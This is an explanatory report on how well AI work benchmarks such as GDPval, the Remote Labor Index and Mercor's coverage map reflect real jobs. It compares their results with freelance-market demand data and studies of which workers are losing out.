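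So far, the skills don't seem to carry over very well, since Claude Fable 5.2 made a big gain on the index but still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. This is weak evidence against Mazeika and colleagues, because a model that scores 41% is still far from able to do everything.

### Working out what the client wants

GDPval's prompts include a lot that a new employee would have to find out. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter versions with, on average, 42% as many tokens. These left out where in the reference files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. For a task like the medical equipment quote, a short prompt might ask for the quote without naming the sheet that has the current prices.

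Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with short prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores can't be compared with GPT-5's 38.8% on the final set.

The short prompts left out details such as where to find the prices, as well as guidance on how to approach the problem. A colleague could supply the first in one sentence, but the second is part of a professional's expertise. The experiment can't show which omission hurt GPT-5's performance more. The human deliverables came from the people who had written the tasks and knew the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how other professionals would have done with the short prompts, and some of them would probably have guessed wrong too.

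GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The problem probably varies a lot between current models. On APEX-Agents 1.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always searched the emails for the client's preferences, while GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did.

In an ordinary job, a worker can ask questions about the task. The Remote Labor Index had nobody to answer questions, and it instructed agents not to ask any. This makes the test harder when a brief is vague, but the benchmark's builders had also filled gaps in the briefs, which makes it easier. The net effect on scores is unknown. Scale AI's HiL-Bench, which lets agents ask, found that they often guessed missing details instead. An agent that does this could do well on complete briefs but badly with a client who leaves things out.

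### Revisions, colleagues and company rules

All three benchmarks grade the first version the agent submits. Freelancers often show the client a draft and then revise it, so grading a single attempt can understate how useful an agent is. In Upwork's test, agents completed more jobs after a round of expert comments, though perhaps partly because they got a second try. On the other hand, benchmark clients never change their minds or give contradictory comments halfway through.

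The benchmarks also leave out work with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index excludes team projects, and Patwardhan et al. say that GDPval doesn't cover communication between people. For the medical equipment quote, GDPval gives the agent a price sheet, while a real account manager might have to ask the warehouse what is in stock and get a manager to approve a discount.

Brand and Burnham add that the tasks are cut off from a company's policies, processes and strategy. For example, a quote could match the price sheet but include a discount the company has decided to stop offering. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require a company's own software or a lot of tacit knowledge (things experienced workers know but have never written down).

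Epoch AI's October test is some evidence that this matters. Agents did worse when they had to infer what was wanted from past examples than when the task was clearly defined. Companies can help agents by writing down more of their rules and giving them access to company records, but this won't help with rules that people follow without noticing.

### Long-running duties and responsibility for mistakes

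On average, professionals rated GDPval's public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how representative they were of the occupation. That is good evidence that the tasks resemble real work, but it doesn't show that a worker who can do all of them can do the job.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* quotes six of the 22 tasks that O*NET lists for lawyers. One is drafting and reviewing documents such as wills, leases and contracts, which suits a benchmark because the result is a file. Another is supervising legal assistants, which is harder to benchmark because it has no deliverable or end date. A supervisor has to notice that an assistant keeps making the same mistake, decide whether to say something, and check a month later whether it helped.

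A test of such duties would need events that arrive over time and an agent that remembers how it handled earlier ones. A simulation could compress months of events into a day but would still have to include the slow consequences of early decisions.

Responsibility is harder to test because it isn't really a skill. A nurse who acts on a wrong care plan may harm a patient and lose their license, while an agent that writes the same plan in GDPval loses one comparison. According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks because the work needs human accountability, customers want to deal with a person, or someone has to be physically present.

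The need for someone to take responsibility for work may protect fewer jobs than it seems to. Companies already take responsibility for the work of junior employees, and they could do the same for an AI's work if serious mistakes were rare enough or easy enough to catch. Benchmarks could help them decide by reporting how serious failures are, as GDPval did for GPT-5, as well as how often they happen.

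### How much US work the benchmarks cover

Mercor's map shows how much work has no benchmark at all. It covers 29 benchmarks and all 923 occupations in O*NET, including physical ones.

Mercor had a language model match each benchmark prompt with every O*NET task it corresponds to. A task counts as covered if it matches at least five prompts, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered. By this definition, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) and 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%).

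The 208 occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, so typically only about a fifth of an occupation's tasks are covered.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and math | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
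| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The five-prompt threshold is stricter than counting any match, but still fairly lenient. Five prompts about leases would count as covering the lawyers' task of drafting documents, even if no benchmark included a will or a patent application. Coverage means only that somebody has tested AI on the task, whether or not AI can do it.

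Other choices make coverage look lower. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved. It also capped the number of benchmarks per job family, and this cap mostly affects software. Mercor warns that any incomplete list biases the result down by an unknown amount, and calls its findings provisional.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure depends on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task. It also includes work such as driving and cleaning, which no test of computer work could cover, so the share of computer work that is missing may be much lower than 90%.

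Mercor sells expert-made tasks to AI developers, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need many more. The list also includes Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, for which it could use private prompts as well as public ones. That should raise the coverage.

The pattern of coverage is probably more reliable than the totals. Benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with high total wages. For example, they cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI could plausibly affect just as much. GDPval favors the same kind of work because it selected its occupations by total wages.

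### Whether freelance demand has followed the scores

If high scores mean AI can replace paid work, clients should be hiring fewer freelancers for the tasks AI does well. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4's results on the simple jobs in Upwork's November 2025 test with two measures of demand.

The earlier measure comes from a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, described in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The study compares each type of work with jobs that rely on manual skills, before and after the release of the relevant AI tools. These were image generators for graphic design and 3D modeling, and ChatGPT for the other types. The later measure is the data company Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork listings from 2025, reported in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026).

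| Type of work | Jobs Claude completed alone | Change in listings after ChatGPT or image generators, to July 2023 | Change in listings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 68% | −21% | – |
| Engineering | 56% | −10% | – |
| Writing | 51% | −30% | −32% |
| Translation | 17% | – | −20% |
| Graphic design and 3D modeling | – | −17% | – |
| IT and networking | – | – | −27% |

Writing fits the expected pattern best. Claude completed about half of the jobs, and demand fell early and kept falling.

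Other job categories match the benchmark results less well. Listings for design and 3D work had fallen by 2023, yet agents still failed most such projects in the Remote Labor Index two years later. Claude completed only 2 of 12 translation jobs, but translation listings fell by a fifth. Clients may accept a rough translation if it is free, whereas the test required work that met a professional's criteria. Listings for IT and networking fell almost as much as those for writing, but the Remote Labor Index doesn't include this work.

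The mismatch between benchmark results and AI's effect on the freelance market is clearest in small jobs. Huxiu reports that in early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was noticeably hurting business in contracts of $500 or less. At the time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about 4% of projects, and the median project in the index cost only $200. One reason is probably that small Upwork contracts include a lot of writing, translation and simple website changes. Another is that a client using ChatGPT can keep asking for changes and doesn't need the result to be as good as a freelancer's.

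### What the OpenAI and Upwork study adds

A November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers for. The spread of AI seems to have changed what clients want from freelancers. Clients now mention AI in a wider range of jobs, and their projects require new mixes of skills.

MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) finds that AI-related projects are larger. Its figures cover listings up to April 2026 and leave out the top 1% of prices. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related listings than for others in the same subcategory and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

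The extra hours and slightly higher rate would make an hourly project about 43% more expensive (1.41 × 1.015 = 1.43). That is close to the 52% for fixed-price jobs, so most of the larger budget probably pays for more work. But the two figures come from different types of contract, and they are associations, which don't show that asking for AI raises spending. Companies that ask for AI may have bigger projects.

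Upwork's own figures, as Huxiu reports them, show a similar split between volume and price. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average contract paid 13% less. Total spending on these contracts therefore rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65).

Some of the new work comes from AI's mistakes. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* that The Guardian found an 87% rise in listings for cleaning up AI output, though freelancers complained that clients offered too little for the work. This fits Brand and Burnham's prediction that people will spend more time checking AI's work. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether there are enough of these jobs to make up for the lost ones.

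### Which workers are losing out

Most independent studies have found that AI has reduced demand for some freelance work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of how firms replace labor with AI, reviews several that found lower demand for writing, coding and image creation. Findings vary more on which workers have lost out.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. In those categories, freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have started treating freelancers as more interchangeable, perhaps because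 AI helps weaker ones produce acceptable work.

That would be bad for experienced, expensive freelancers, and INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* describes a study in which high earners lost the most jobs and pay. But Oxford Internet Institute researchers found that while demand in writing and translation fell most for experienced workers, demand in coding fell for novices. They also found that total demand for freelancers had risen since ChatGPT's release, and that demand for chatbot and language-processing work had almost tripled.

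More recent data suggest that beginners are now having a harder time. Huxiu reports that the number of entry-level Upwork projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Entry-level work therefore shrank by about 13% relative to the market.

A similar change has appeared among employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work instead of helping people do it.

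At the time, the best agents completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. If AI caused the fall, employers didn't wait for agents that could do whole projects. Perhaps senior staff had begun giving AI the small tasks they used to give juniors, which is the change Brand and Burnham describe.

### Why demand data can't settle the question

A missing listing doesn't show what the client did instead. They may have used AI and got work as good as a freelancer's, used AI and accepted worse work, hired someone elsewhere, or dropped the project. Only the first would count as a success on the Remote Labor Index.

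Listings can also fall for reasons that affect the whole marketplace. Part of the 32% fall in writing listings may have nothing to do with AI, which may be one reason Siddiq and Zhang's 7% is so much lower. Comparing work exposed to AI with other work helps, but AI can also affect the comparison group, for example if writers who can't find jobs start competing for other work.

Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which contracts and earnings held steady, but established freelancers made less than half as many bids and some changed fields. Contract data alone would not have shown these changes.

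Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because economic data lag behind what a technology can do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change how they worked. Steady demand for a type of work could therefore mean that AI can't do it, or that clients haven't yet tried using AI for it.

Researchers would get better evidence by following the same clients over time, recording which jobs they stopped posting and asking what they did instead. Graders could then hold the AI's work for those clients to the same standard as the freelancers' earlier work.
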